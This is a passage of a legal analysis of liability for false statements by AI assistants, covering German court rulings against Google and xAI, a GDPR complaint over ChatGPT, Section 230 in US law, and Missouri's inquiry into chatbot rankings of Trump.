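The judges prohibited those statements anyway. In Germany, a defendant who makes a factual claim that could seriously damage someone's reputation must prove it, and anonymous reviews prove only that someone complained. Google had turned the complaints into factual statements in its own words. This makes the ruling considerably broader than a ban on confusing one company with another, because summarising customer reviews is a large part of what AI search does. Google might have had a better defence if it had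 written that some reviewers reported these problems.

Some of the prohibited statements were opinions. The judges classified the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices as mainly a value judgment, which German law protects even when it is harsh. It lost that protection because it was based on a nonexistent connection to other companies. The judges also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and no person at Google held it. They wrote that offering AI search was primarily a commercial activity and only secondarily a contribution to public debate. American courts would probably strongly resist this reasoning because of the First Amendment.

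### What the court refused, and what Google must do

The publishers also asked the court to prohibit a statement that they worked with a certain debt collection agency. The court refused because working with a debt collector is not discreditable enough to make Google prove the statement true. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, and their affidavit did not mention the agency.

The other refusal is odd. The publishers objected to a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner, and the judges held that neither AI Overview contained it. They wrote that readers might at most draw that conclusion themselves, and that Google did not have to anticipate every conclusion. But the official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026; LG stands for *Landgericht*, a regional court), reproduces the first AI Overview in full. Its last sentence is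 a warning about a known scheme that sells subscriptions "auf unseriöse Weise" (in a dubious manner) and collects debts. The judges may have read this as describing the scheme and not the publishers, but it seems more likely that they overlooked it.

Google must not repeat eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary in the form in which they appeared in the AI Overviews. The judges declined to limit the order to Germany. For each breach, a court could fine Google up to €250,000 or order its managers detained for up to six months. No court has imposed either penalty. Google must also pay 80% of the costs.

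Rewording is a problem here too, as in Keene's case. German courts generally extend such orders to statements that are the same in substance, so an order barring Google from saying "scam" would also cover "swindle". But the courts impose fines only for a culpable breach, and the fines go to the state. If the accusation reappeared, fault would therefore be at issue again, and Google would have to defend the filter or other correction it had used, much as it would before an American jury.

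### Grok's post about Campact

Campact is a German association that runs political campaigns. On August 6, 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on public money. According to the list, a high share of Campact's funding came from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

The Hamburg court held in its order, LG Hamburg (2025), that xAI had to prove that the claim was true because the claim was damaging in its context. xAI had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on this point, so the court treated the claim as false. According to *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court asserted jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association.

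The judges held xAI responsible for the post even though an AI had written it. xAI operated the account and, by presenting the statement there, had at least adopted it as its own. The judges did not accept that X users would discount a statement merely because it came from Grok. They observed that Grok's output describes its answers as based on facts, which gives users more reason to believe them.

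The order offers limited guidance on what would happen if a developer contested such a case. xAI submitted no evidence, so the judges had little to weigh, and they wrote two sentences on responsibility. The case also involved a public post, which the company presented to the world through an account. A false answer in a private chat is not presented that way, but the Munich reasoning would cover it more easily because it relies on the company having produced the text.

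This difference could also matter for a deployer that builds a search product on another company's model. Under the Hamburg reasoning, the deployer seems responsible because its name is on the answer. The Munich judges gave more weight to control over the algorithms, which the deployer and the developer would share. A plaintiff could reasonably sue the deployer first, since it can at least remove the answer from its own product.

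### A contrary ruling in Berlin, and support in Aachen

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court described the same Google feature very differently. The plaintiff in LG Berlin II (2026) distributes branded perfumes. When users asked for "fragrance twins", meaning cheaper imitations, Google's AI listed sellers that compare their products to the plaintiff's brands. The plaintiff sued under trade mark and unfair competition law and lost.

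The Berlin judges held that Google neither presents AI Overviews as its own content nor adopts them. In their view, a reasonably attentive user sees AI Overviews as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write anything itself. They added that Google does not direct the answer, because the answer's content depends on what other people have published.

Some of the conflict comes from the legal test. A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication, and few people would think that Google sells perfume. The answers also seem to have summarised real web pages correctly. The law firm SKW Schwarz reads both courts as asking whether users understand the AI's output as the company's own statement.

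The courts still disagree about whether Google controls its AI's answers. On defamation, the Munich view is more convincing because Google designs the system that selects and combines the sources, even though nobody there decides what the AI will generate about a perfume or a publisher. The Berlin reasoning is also little help to a company when no source contains the accusation.

The regional court in Aachen followed it on September 24, 2026. A doctor and former professor had learned that Google's AI Mode, which answers questions at greater length than an AI Overview, confused him with another former professor. According to *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, an account by the law firm Löffel Abrar, the AI attributed criminal proceedings for sexual coercion to him. He asked Google to delete the text the day he learned of it. Google declined, and did not change its position after a lawyer's letter.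 The court issued the order without hearing from Google, less than four weeks after he learned of the answer.

The Aachen court relied on Google's knowledge of the error, so its order does not show that a company is responsible before anyone complains. The court also thought Google could easily have discovered that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That is optimistic as a general method, because a model that accepts every objection would also withdraw true statements. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich judges suggested, is a better test.

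In an earlier case, a Frankfurt court ruled in September 2025 against plastic surgeons who had objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. It found the text "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. The surgeons had relied on competition law, and heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court accepted in principle that false AI text could unlawfully obstruct a business. Competition law may therefore give companies a second way to challenge such text.

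### Google's appeal

Google announced on June 12, 2026 that it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes the company as saying that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not how AI Overviews work in general. In Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026), a spokesperson also said that the vast majority of AI Overviews are accurate. That may be true, but a low error rate does not defeat a claim that seeks only to stop one false statement, though it would be more relevant to negligence.

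There appears to be no appeal decision in either case so far. Both the Munich and Hamburg rulings are interim measures, which German courts grant on limited evidence to prevent harm before a full trial. According to the published version of the Hamburg order, it is unknown whether the order has become final. Interim cases like these cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, which can therefore settle the disagreement between Munich and Berlin only if someone brings a full lawsuit.

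### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the duty of accuracy

Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It generated a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made it more frightening and easier to believe.

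In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for Holmen with Norway's data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also applies in Norway. Defamation law would be hard for Holmen to use if nobody else had seen the answer, but the GDPR covers the handling of personal data whether or not a third party reads the result. However, it protects only living people, not companies. The Munich judges refused to apply it to the publishers for that reason, and it would not help Pellworth either.

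Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, data that is inaccurate given the purpose it is used for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and a company normally has a month to respond to a request. People don't have to prove financial loss to use this right. Compensation is a separate claim under Article 82, and a company can avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

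OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is meant to generate plausible text and that the company tells users to check the facts. A task force of European data protection authorities considered this kind of argument in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT. It concluded that warnings help users avoid misunderstandings but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy, because users are likely to take the answers as fact.

### Correcting a model that has no record to edit

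If a bank has the wrong criminal record in a customer's file, an employee can find the entry and change it. ChatGPT's model has no such entry for Holmen, and the parameters that produced the murder story also affect answers about many other people. Probably no training document accused him of murder. If so, OpenAI could search all its data and find nothing to delete.

OpenAI has several imperfect ways to respond. It can filter finished answers, which leaves the model unchanged. It can fine-tune the model on correct answers, but this may work only for questions similar to the examples, and training on sentences that deny the murders could strengthen the connection between his name and the crime. Researchers have also tried editing the parameters that seem to produce a particular claim, but this can affect related answers, and the claim may return when a user rephrases the question. Retraining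 from scratch is very expensive, and the new model could still produce an invented story.

According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web. But the false information might still be in the model, as noyb objected, because search results can hide a problem without removing it. To find out whether the model had a trained-in bias against him or had invented the murders once, someone would have to ask about him repeatedly with web search off, using the version that produced the story.

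How much OpenAI must correct depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, and that people's rights therefore apply to the product's inputs and outputs. On that view, a filter that reliably stopped the murder story might be enough. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, decided that regulators must examine each model individually. A regulator that could extract personal data from a model's parameters would have a stronger case for ordering changes to the model.

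noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, fine-tune the model and pay a fine. The GDPR usually gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office, which for OpenAI would be Ireland. noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by directing the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office does not make the decisions about the product. No authority appears to have published a decision on the complaint.

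## Section 230: does the US immunity for online services cover AI answers?

The Munich judges decided that an AI Overview was Google's own text and not information from other people's websites. American courts face a similar question under Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for what others post. If Section 230 covered AI answers, most of the American suits against Google and OpenAI would fail before anyone argued about warnings, fault or damages. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether it covers a defamatory answer from an AI assistant. The statute very probably doesn't cover an accusation invented by the model, but it is harder to tell whether it covers answers that draw on real web pages.

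### What the statute covers

Congress passed Section 230 partly because of a libel case. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of an anonymous post that accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would probably have escaped liability, so the ruling penalised companies for moderating.

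Subsection (c)(1) removes that penalty. Under it, no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". For example, someone who defames a person on Facebook is responsible for the post, but Meta is not (Reason, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, 2026).

Almost any website or app counts as an interactive computer service. The term "information content provider" is harder to apply. Subsection (f)(3) defines it as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part," for the "creation or development" of information that people receive online. Immunity often depends on this definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *Section 230*. The word "another" limits the protection to content that someone else made. Because the definition includes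 anyone responsible "in part", a company that helped create a falsehood cannot rely on Section 230 merely because a user helped too.

Where Section 230 applies, it generally protects a service even if the service knows about the harmful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted offensive advertisements about the Oklahoma City bombing with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on them. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though AOL knew about the posts, and most courts have followed that ruling. So if the immunity covered the assistant's answer about Pellworth Windows, the firm's letter and invoices would not make the AI company liable.

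### The material contribution test

Many courts decide whether a service helped develop unlawful content by asking whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. This test comes largely from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The website matched people looking for rooms and required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. It used the answers to filter listings and emails. It also had an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted.

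The court held that Section 230 did not protect the filtering, because the company had built the alleged discrimination into it. The text box was different. Users could write discriminatory things there, but the company had not encouraged them to, and the immunity applied. (Roommates.com won the case anyway in 2012, when the same court held that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate. A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove the claim.)

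In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an appeals court applied similar reasoning to search results. Colin O'Kroley had searched for his own name on Google and found an entry that seemed to connect him with a case of indecency with a child. The snippet had run together text about two neighbouring entries in a list of Texas cases, and his was not the indecency case. The court held that "automated editorial acts" such as removing spaces and changing the font did not materially contribute to the alleged defamation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

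*O'Kroley* is the most useful precedent for a company whose AI mixes up two people, as Bing did with Jeffery Battle. But Google had only shortened and displayed existing text, not written a sentence connecting O'Kroley to the crime.

A company can also be responsible for developing information that existed before it got involved. Accusearch bought people's confidential telephone records from outside researchers and sold them on its website. Another federal appeals court held that Accusearch had helped develop the unlawful content by paying for the records in order to make them public. More recently, a court denied the data company LiveRamp immunity over the dossiers it compiled on individuals, because it was at least partly responsible for creating them (Goldman, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*). An AI answer to "Who is Robby Starbuck?" is also a sort of dossier, though much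 shorter.

### When selection becomes a company's own speech

Most courts have allowed services to choose which posts to show people without losing the immunity. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), an appeals court held that Facebook was immune even though its algorithms suggested Hamas content to users, because they matched content to users in the same way regardless of its subject.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) departs from this. TikTok's recommendation feed showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. Earlier in the summer of 2024, the Supreme Court had treated some platforms' selection and arrangement of posts as their own expression under the First Amendment. The Third Circuit appeals court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, they could not also be information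 from somebody else, so Section 230 did not protect them.

The same argument could apply to an assistant that finds 40 reviews of Pellworth and quotes only the worst one, since the AI company's product selected that review even though the reviewer wrote every word. But a defamation claim would still require a false statement. Choosing a review is not a false statement, so Pellworth would have to argue that the selection implied something false, such as that most customers had been cheated.

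The Third Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in Delaware, but Starbuck sued in a state court, which does not have to follow them. Federal judges in California have been more cautious. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg held in *Suddeth v. Meta* that Section 230 protected Meta when its algorithms spread fraudulent advertisements, because the tools were neutral and the scammers had chosen the content. That August, Judge Edward Davila held in *Meta v. Bonta* that social media feeds mostly reflect users' interests and are not the platforms' own expression. He did not discuss Section 230, but Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts: Part Deux* (2026) observes that the immunity should cover such feeds under his reasoning.

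The law firm also warns that AI features which generate new text may lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection. Losing First Amendment protection would matter less for false accusations of crime, since the First Amendment already allows defamation suits, subject to the rules on fault.

### Why the immunity probably does not reach invented claims

Suppose an assistant falsely tells a homeowner that Ohio's attorney general is suing Pellworth. No one else provided that information. The developer trained the model and runs the product that generated the sentence, so on an ordinary reading of (f)(3), the developer is at least partly responsible for it.

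Justice Neil Gorsuch seemed to share this view when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. He contrasted picking or analysing content with the poems and polemics that AI can generate, and GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* interprets the remark as suggesting that chatbots would not have the immunity. The remark is weak authority because Gorsuch was setting up a question to a lawyer, and the Court later disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230.

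Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, have also said that it does not protect this kind of output. Cox told The Washington Post in 2023 that, to be protected, a company must not have contributed to creating or developing the content. A former legislator's comments 27 years after the law passed do not bind a court, but these match the words of the statute.

Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason, argues that immunity for claims an AI invents would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". When Facebook is immune from liability for a defamatory post, the victim can still sue the person who wrote it. The victim of an anonymous post may have nobody to sue in practice, but Congress still left the author liable. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to protect a company when there is no other author.

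### The case for immunity

Jess Miers made the developers' case for immunity in the online publication Techdirt in March 2023, writing that ChatGPT was "entirely driven by third-party input" because it produced nothing until a user gave it a prompt and then relied on text that other people had written. On this view, ChatGPT resembles a search engine that creates snippets. Two federal trial courts have protected search engines from claims over automatic search suggestions, reasoning that a suggestion shows only that other websites and users have connected a name with a word. A language model also predicts words from patterns in other people's text.

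Search suggestions are an imperfect comparison because, as the Munich court reasoned, a suggestion only adds to the user's question. In the United States, Google might therefore be immune for suggesting "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" but not for the AI answer.

The developers have a better textual argument in subsection (f)(4), which protects providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A summary of ten reviews is a digest in the ordinary sense, and the wording shows that Congress expected protected services to do more than display whole documents. But the subsection only helps establish that the company is the right kind of service. The company would still need to show that the information came from someone else, and an accusation that appears in none of the sources is not a digest of them.

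Developers can also point to the user's role. OpenAI has argued, outside Section 230, that the content of a ChatGPT conversation includes the user's input as well as the model's output. If a competitor asks for a news story about how Pellworth steals deposits, the accusation comes from the competitor. Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. A user who neutrally asks whether Pellworth is reliable makes no accusation, so the user's role would not help the developer.

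Much of the disagreement is about what "information" means. If it means words and scattered facts, nearly everything a model generates comes from others. But so does nearly everything in a journalist's article, and nobody thinks a newspaper gets immunity for its own online articles because its reporters learned English and the facts from other people. If "information" means the particular statement that harmed the plaintiff, no one else provided an invented accusation. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* likewise concludes that the argument that chatbots merely remix existing material should fail when a plaintiff can prove that the false information never existed before. Under that test, Pellworth would need to show that no earlier page contained the accusation, which could be difficult without access to the training data.

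There is also a practical argument for immunity. *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, predicts that without immunity, a flood of lawsuits would harm consumers. It recommends that Congress expand the statute to protect AI-generated content, which suggests that the current wording may not be enough. Smaller companies might leave the market, and others could stop answering questions about people, as Meta apparently did when it removed Starbuck's name from its assistant's written answers. Users would then lose accurate information about contractors and politicians along with the false claims.

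The rules on fault already reduce this danger. OpenAI won *Walters* without Section 230, but only after nearly two years and a round of discovery. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that the immunity's real benefit is ending weak cases early. That is a good reason for Congress to consider some protection for developers, but it doesn't turn an invented sentence into content from someone else, which Section 230 requires.

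Miers, who now teaches law at the University of Akron, has since changed her position. She told Reason that providers at least partly create chatbot output and so fall outside Section 230. She expects that AI will eventually need its own immunity.

### Four answers about Pellworth

Suppose an assistant searches the web and finds 40 reviews of Pellworth. Of these, 37 are from satisfied customers, two complain about late work, and one falsely claims that Pellworth "took my deposit and vanished". The assistant could use these reviews in several ways.

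| Answer | Example | Does Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | One reviewer wrote that Pellworth "took my deposit and vanished" | Very probably, with some doubt in the Third Circuit |
| Fair summary | Most reviewers were satisfied, but one accuses the firm of keeping a deposit | Contested, but probably yes |
| Invented accusation | Ohio's attorney general is suing Pellworth for fraud | Very probably not |
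| Hostile summary from trained-in bias | Pellworth is known for taking deposits and disappearing | Contested, but probably not |

The quotation is the easiest one for the company to defend, because the reviewer wrote the defamatory words and Pellworth can sue the reviewer. Under *Zeran*, the company would remain immune even if it kept displaying the quotation after a complaint. But the immunity covers only the quoted words. If the assistant adds that the review "confirms a pattern of fraud", that comment comes from the company's product. A quotation that the model makes up and attributes to a real reviewer isn't protected as a quotation either.

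The fair summary is in the model's own words, and lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that courts may treat a platform's summary of user reviews as new content. But the material contribution test concerns the part of the content that makes it unlawful, and an accurate paraphrase adds nothing to the reviewer's accusation. It would be odd if a company had immunity for quoting a long review in full but lost it for accurately reporting the same review in twelve words. If the model dropped the attribution to one reviewer and stated as fact that Pellworth keeps deposits, however, it would turn one person's claim into an assertion by the assistant.

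None of the 40 reviews contains the invented accusation, so there is no other content provider unless the user supplied the claim in a prompt. Mix-ups are slightly harder to judge because the pages about Minnesota's solar lawsuits were real. Google could cite *O'Kroley* and argue that its system had only put Wolf River's name beside them. That argument seems unlikely to work if, as Wolf River alleges, none of the cited pages made the accusation.

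The hostile summary is the most difficult case, and the one that depends on trained-in bias. The model had a real accusation to work from. The developer will say that any tilt against Pellworth came from text other people wrote, and that its training procedure treated every company alike. Pellworth would answer that the reviews were overwhelmingly favourable and that the damaging part of the answer, the firm's supposed reputation for disappearing, came from the model.

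Swapping another firm's name into the same 40 reviews could help decide this. If the model summarized the reviews 100 times with each name, and 80 summaries described Pellworth as a habitual cheat but only 5 described the other firm that way, the reviews could not explain the difference. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts usually call an algorithm neutral when it treats the challenged content much like other content. A model that summarizes identical reviews more harshly because of a name does not fit that description well. The developer could still argue that the procedure was neutral even if the result was not. No court appears to have addressed this argument for a language model.

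The cause of the bias would affect the strength of Pellworth's case. If the developer had deliberately trained the model to disparage the firm, *Roommates.com* would make it very hard for the developer to claim immunity. If a poisoner had planted the story, the developer could argue that the false information came from the poisoner. That argument would be decent if the answer closely repeated the planted text, but weaker if the model had made up similar new accusations.

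### Deployers and people who share answers

If the developer counts as the author, a deployer that displays answers from the developer's model could argue that the developer is "another information content provider" and claim the immunity for itself. If a home improvement app passed Pellworth's name to another company's model and displayed whatever came back, the app's owner might be protected even though the developer was not.

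That argument would get weaker as the deployer did more. If the deployer wrote standing instructions for the model to be blunt about bad contractors, or built the search system that retrieved the wrong pages, it may have materially contributed to the false statement. A dataset host that only distributes other people's text has a more conventional claim to the immunity.

Section 230 also protects users. California's Supreme Court held in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) that an individual who reposts someone else's defamatory material online can be immune. A homeowner who copies the assistant's false answer into an online neighbourhood group could therefore argue that the AI company provided it, which would remove much of the homeowner's liability as a republisher. The immunity would not cover accusations the homeowner added, or reading the answer aloud at a meeting, because that is not online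 publication.

### The rulings so far

The closest decision, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertising. The plaintiffs lost money on Chinese penny stocks after clicking on fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates extra text and images for an advertiser's message. In March 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, on the same day that he protected Meta's algorithms in *Suddeth*. He accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording but held that it was "still the creation of Meta".

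Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says the decision can be read to mean that the immunity covers text a model reproduces word for word but not new text it generates. This reading would be bad for Google and OpenAI. Their position is in one respect worse than Meta's, because Meta's customers asked for advertisements promising huge returns, while nobody asked Google to invent a murder sentence for James Keene.

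*Bouck* has limited weight, however. Judge Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and his rulings as a trial judge don't bind other courts. In June he dismissed the case for a different reason. If Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, the claim was really about securities fraud, which a federal statute barred the plaintiffs from bringing under state law.

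The defamation cases have not settled whether Section 230 covers AI answers. Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck* rested on damages, publication and actual malice, and the Delaware Superior Court did not mention Section 230 in its opinion. Google can still raise the defence later. In *Walters*, Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI on grounds other than Section 230. The companies may believe the defence would fail, or may not want to risk an early precedent against them.

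OpenAI has invoked Section 230 against the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. No court appears to have ruled on that defence yet. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, did not raise it in a suit over its product. One observer quoted in Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that such companies doubt the defence is valid. A March 2026 suit by three teenagers against xAI, over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs, could also test the immunity.

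A company with a good Section 230 argument may now have to wait longer to win on it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals that Meta had brought as soon as a trial court refused to apply Section 230 to several claims. Meta had argued that it could appeal at once because the statute is an immunity. Judge Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, wrote for the court that it lacked jurisdiction. According to Masnick, the court treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A developer in California that loses this argument at the start will usually have to go through discovery, and possibly a trial, before it can appeal. This would considerably help plaintiffs who need internal emails to prove actual malice.

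### Bills to change the immunity

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed the (c)(1) protection from a service whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence", as the National Law Review quotes it. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

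The bill would have changed little for invented accusations, which Section 230 probably doesn't protect anyway. It would mainly have affected quotations and fair summaries. An AI search product that accurately quoted a false review could have lost an immunity that an ordinary search engine kept for displaying the same words. The bill might also have removed immunity from websites that use AI to moderate posts, although a federal court held in *Ryan v. X* (2024) that this does not forfeit the protection. Reason opposes a blanket exclusion because responsibility for an answer can depend on what the user asked and which safeguards the developer had.

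Other proposals would end Section 230 for everyone. Hawley supports full repeal, and in December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal it two years after enactment. Neither a repeal nor a specific exclusion for AI appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though its supporters can introduce it again. (Separate bills would create new duties for AI developers without changing the immunity.)

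If Section 230 were repealed, the First Amendment would still block some claims against companies that carry other people's speech, but it probably protects them less than Section 230 does, according to Brannon and Holmes's *Section 230* (2024). The older rules on distributors would matter again, so a company whose assistant quoted the false review of Pellworth could become liable if it kept displaying the quotation after receiving Pellworth's letter and invoices.

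## When the bias is opinion: Missouri's inquiry into chatbots' rankings of Trump

Immunity matters only if an answer is unlawful, and an assistant can lose a company a lot of business with lawful answers. It could rank Pellworth Windows last of six Ohio installers, mention two late jobs but not the 37 satisfied customers, and advise every homeowner to try someone else. It could do this for years without writing a sentence that Pellworth could prove false.

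In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, complained to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta that chatbots had ranked President Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He relied on consumer-protection law, not defamation law.

### One question to six chatbots

The evidence came from MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as censorship by technology companies. On June 23, 2025, its researchers asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last. Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot gave no ranking.

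In its letter to Microsoft, the Missouri Attorney General's office (2025) wrongly counted Copilot among three chatbots that "rated President Donald Trump dead last". The mistake is awkward because the letter accuses Microsoft of distorting facts. The office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names only the other three chatbots as ranking him last, though it still accuses Copilot of a misleading answer.

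One answer per chatbot cannot establish a trained-in bias, and neither can Starbuck's comparison between himself and Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the chatbots could also search the web, so their rankings may have come partly from the pages they found.

The answers show how much a ranking depends on judgment. Four mentioned Trump's remark about "very fine people on both sides" after the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville. Gemini's and ChatGPT's answers counted it against him, while Grok's noted that he later condemned neo-Nazis and DeepSeek's credited him with condemning antisemitism strongly. The two answers that ranked him first also cited his decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Researchers can check whether he made the remark and moved the embassy, but they have to use their own judgment to decide how much each should count.

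### Fact, opinion and what an opinion implies

The leading American case on this distinction is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach in Ohio, had testified about a brawl at a match. A newspaper columnist wrote that anyone who had been there knew in his heart that Milkovich had lied under oath. The Ohio courts treated this as opinion, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and refused to create a separate constitutional exemption for everything called opinion.

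The Court reasoned that writing "in my opinion" before "Jones is a liar" changes little, because readers will assume that the writer knows facts that support the charge. Liability depends on whether the statement asserts or implies a fact that someone could prove false. An accusation of perjury does, since a jury can compare the coach's testimony with other evidence. But the Court thought that a writer could safely call a mayor ignorant for accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin.

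Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether to hire Pellworth, and it answers, "I'd look elsewhere, because Pellworth's windows are ugly and cost more than they're worth." Because this is pure opinion, Pellworth could lose the sale and still have no defamation claim, even if the developer had deliberately trained the model to be rude about the company.

A second answer might be "Two reviewers say Pellworth finished late, so I wouldn't trust it with a deadline." Here the assistant gives the facts behind its opinion. If the reviews exist and are accurate, courts generally protect the opinion because readers can judge it for themselves. Leaving out the 37 favourable reviews might still imply something false if the answer presented the two critical ones as typical, but selective quotation alone is rarely enough for liability.

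The third answer is "In my opinion, nobody should hand Pellworth a deposit." A homeowner would probably infer that Pellworth has kept people's deposits, even though the answer doesn't directly accuse the firm of anything. Pellworth can disprove that inference from its records. Of the three answers, this one is the most like the column about Milkovich, and the only one that gives Pellworth a reasonable chance of winning.

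Even then, Ohio law could be an obstacle. In *Vail v. Plain Dealer* (1995), Ohio's Supreme Court held that the state constitution separately protects opinion, and that judges should consider a statement's wording, its context, and whether it can be verified. Context helped the newspaper because readers expect opinions in a column. It may help an AI company less, because people often ask assistants for information, and a homeowner may assume that a system able to search thousands of reviews has a factual reason for its warning.

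Trump's place in a ranking is much closer to the first answer. A sentence supporting the ranking could still be defamatory if, for example, the chatbot invented an antisemitic speech and attributed it to Trump, though he would have to prove actual malice.

### Missouri's consumer-protection theory

Bailey's theory avoids this problem by focusing on how the companies describe their products. The Missouri Merchandising Practices Act prohibits deception in the sale and advertising of goods and services. Bailey argued that the companies present chatbots as neutral sources of fact, so customers who get slanted answers are not getting what the companies promised. A state could in principle prove this without showing that any particular opinion was false.

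However, the letter to Microsoft doesn't quote any advertisements. Its main evidence of deception is the ranking itself, which it claims disregards "objective historical facts" by putting Trump last. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, replies that no ranking from best to worst can be objective, because it depends on the values of whoever makes it. The prompt also asked for a judgment, so a user who got one had little reason to feel deceived.

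Bailey's office asked Microsoft whether it had ever had a policy of designing its algorithms to disfavour people over their politics, and whether it had reason to believe the algorithms did so in practice. These are sensible questions, since they distinguish deliberate design from unintended bias. The office also requested all documents about suppressing any input to produce a "deliberately curated response", and all records of the training data and weighting behind Trump's ranking. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that the request about suppressed inputs could cover virtually every document on how a company trained its model.

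The press release called this a "formal demand letter", but the letter requested "voluntary compliance", with answers within about 30 days. It also hinted that Microsoft might lose a federal immunity for "neutral publishers" if its chatbot's answers were biased. Section 230 does not make immunity depend on neutrality, as Brown explains.

A successful case would have done little for the person disparaged. The Missouri statute lets the attorney general sue, as well as people who bought or leased something for personal or household use and lost money because of the deception. A ChatGPT subscriber might qualify, but Trump and Pellworth do not, because they are complaining about answers that other people received.

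### The free-speech objection, and what came of the letters

Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general cannot threaten a consumer-protection case to change how companies' products rank the president. The main precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously let that claim proceed. Officials may criticise speech and enforce ordinary laws, but they may not use their power over a company to suppress speech they could not punish directly.

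Missouri had made a related argument itself in *Murthy v. Missouri*, when it accused the Biden administration of pressuring social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. The Supreme Court rejected that case in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

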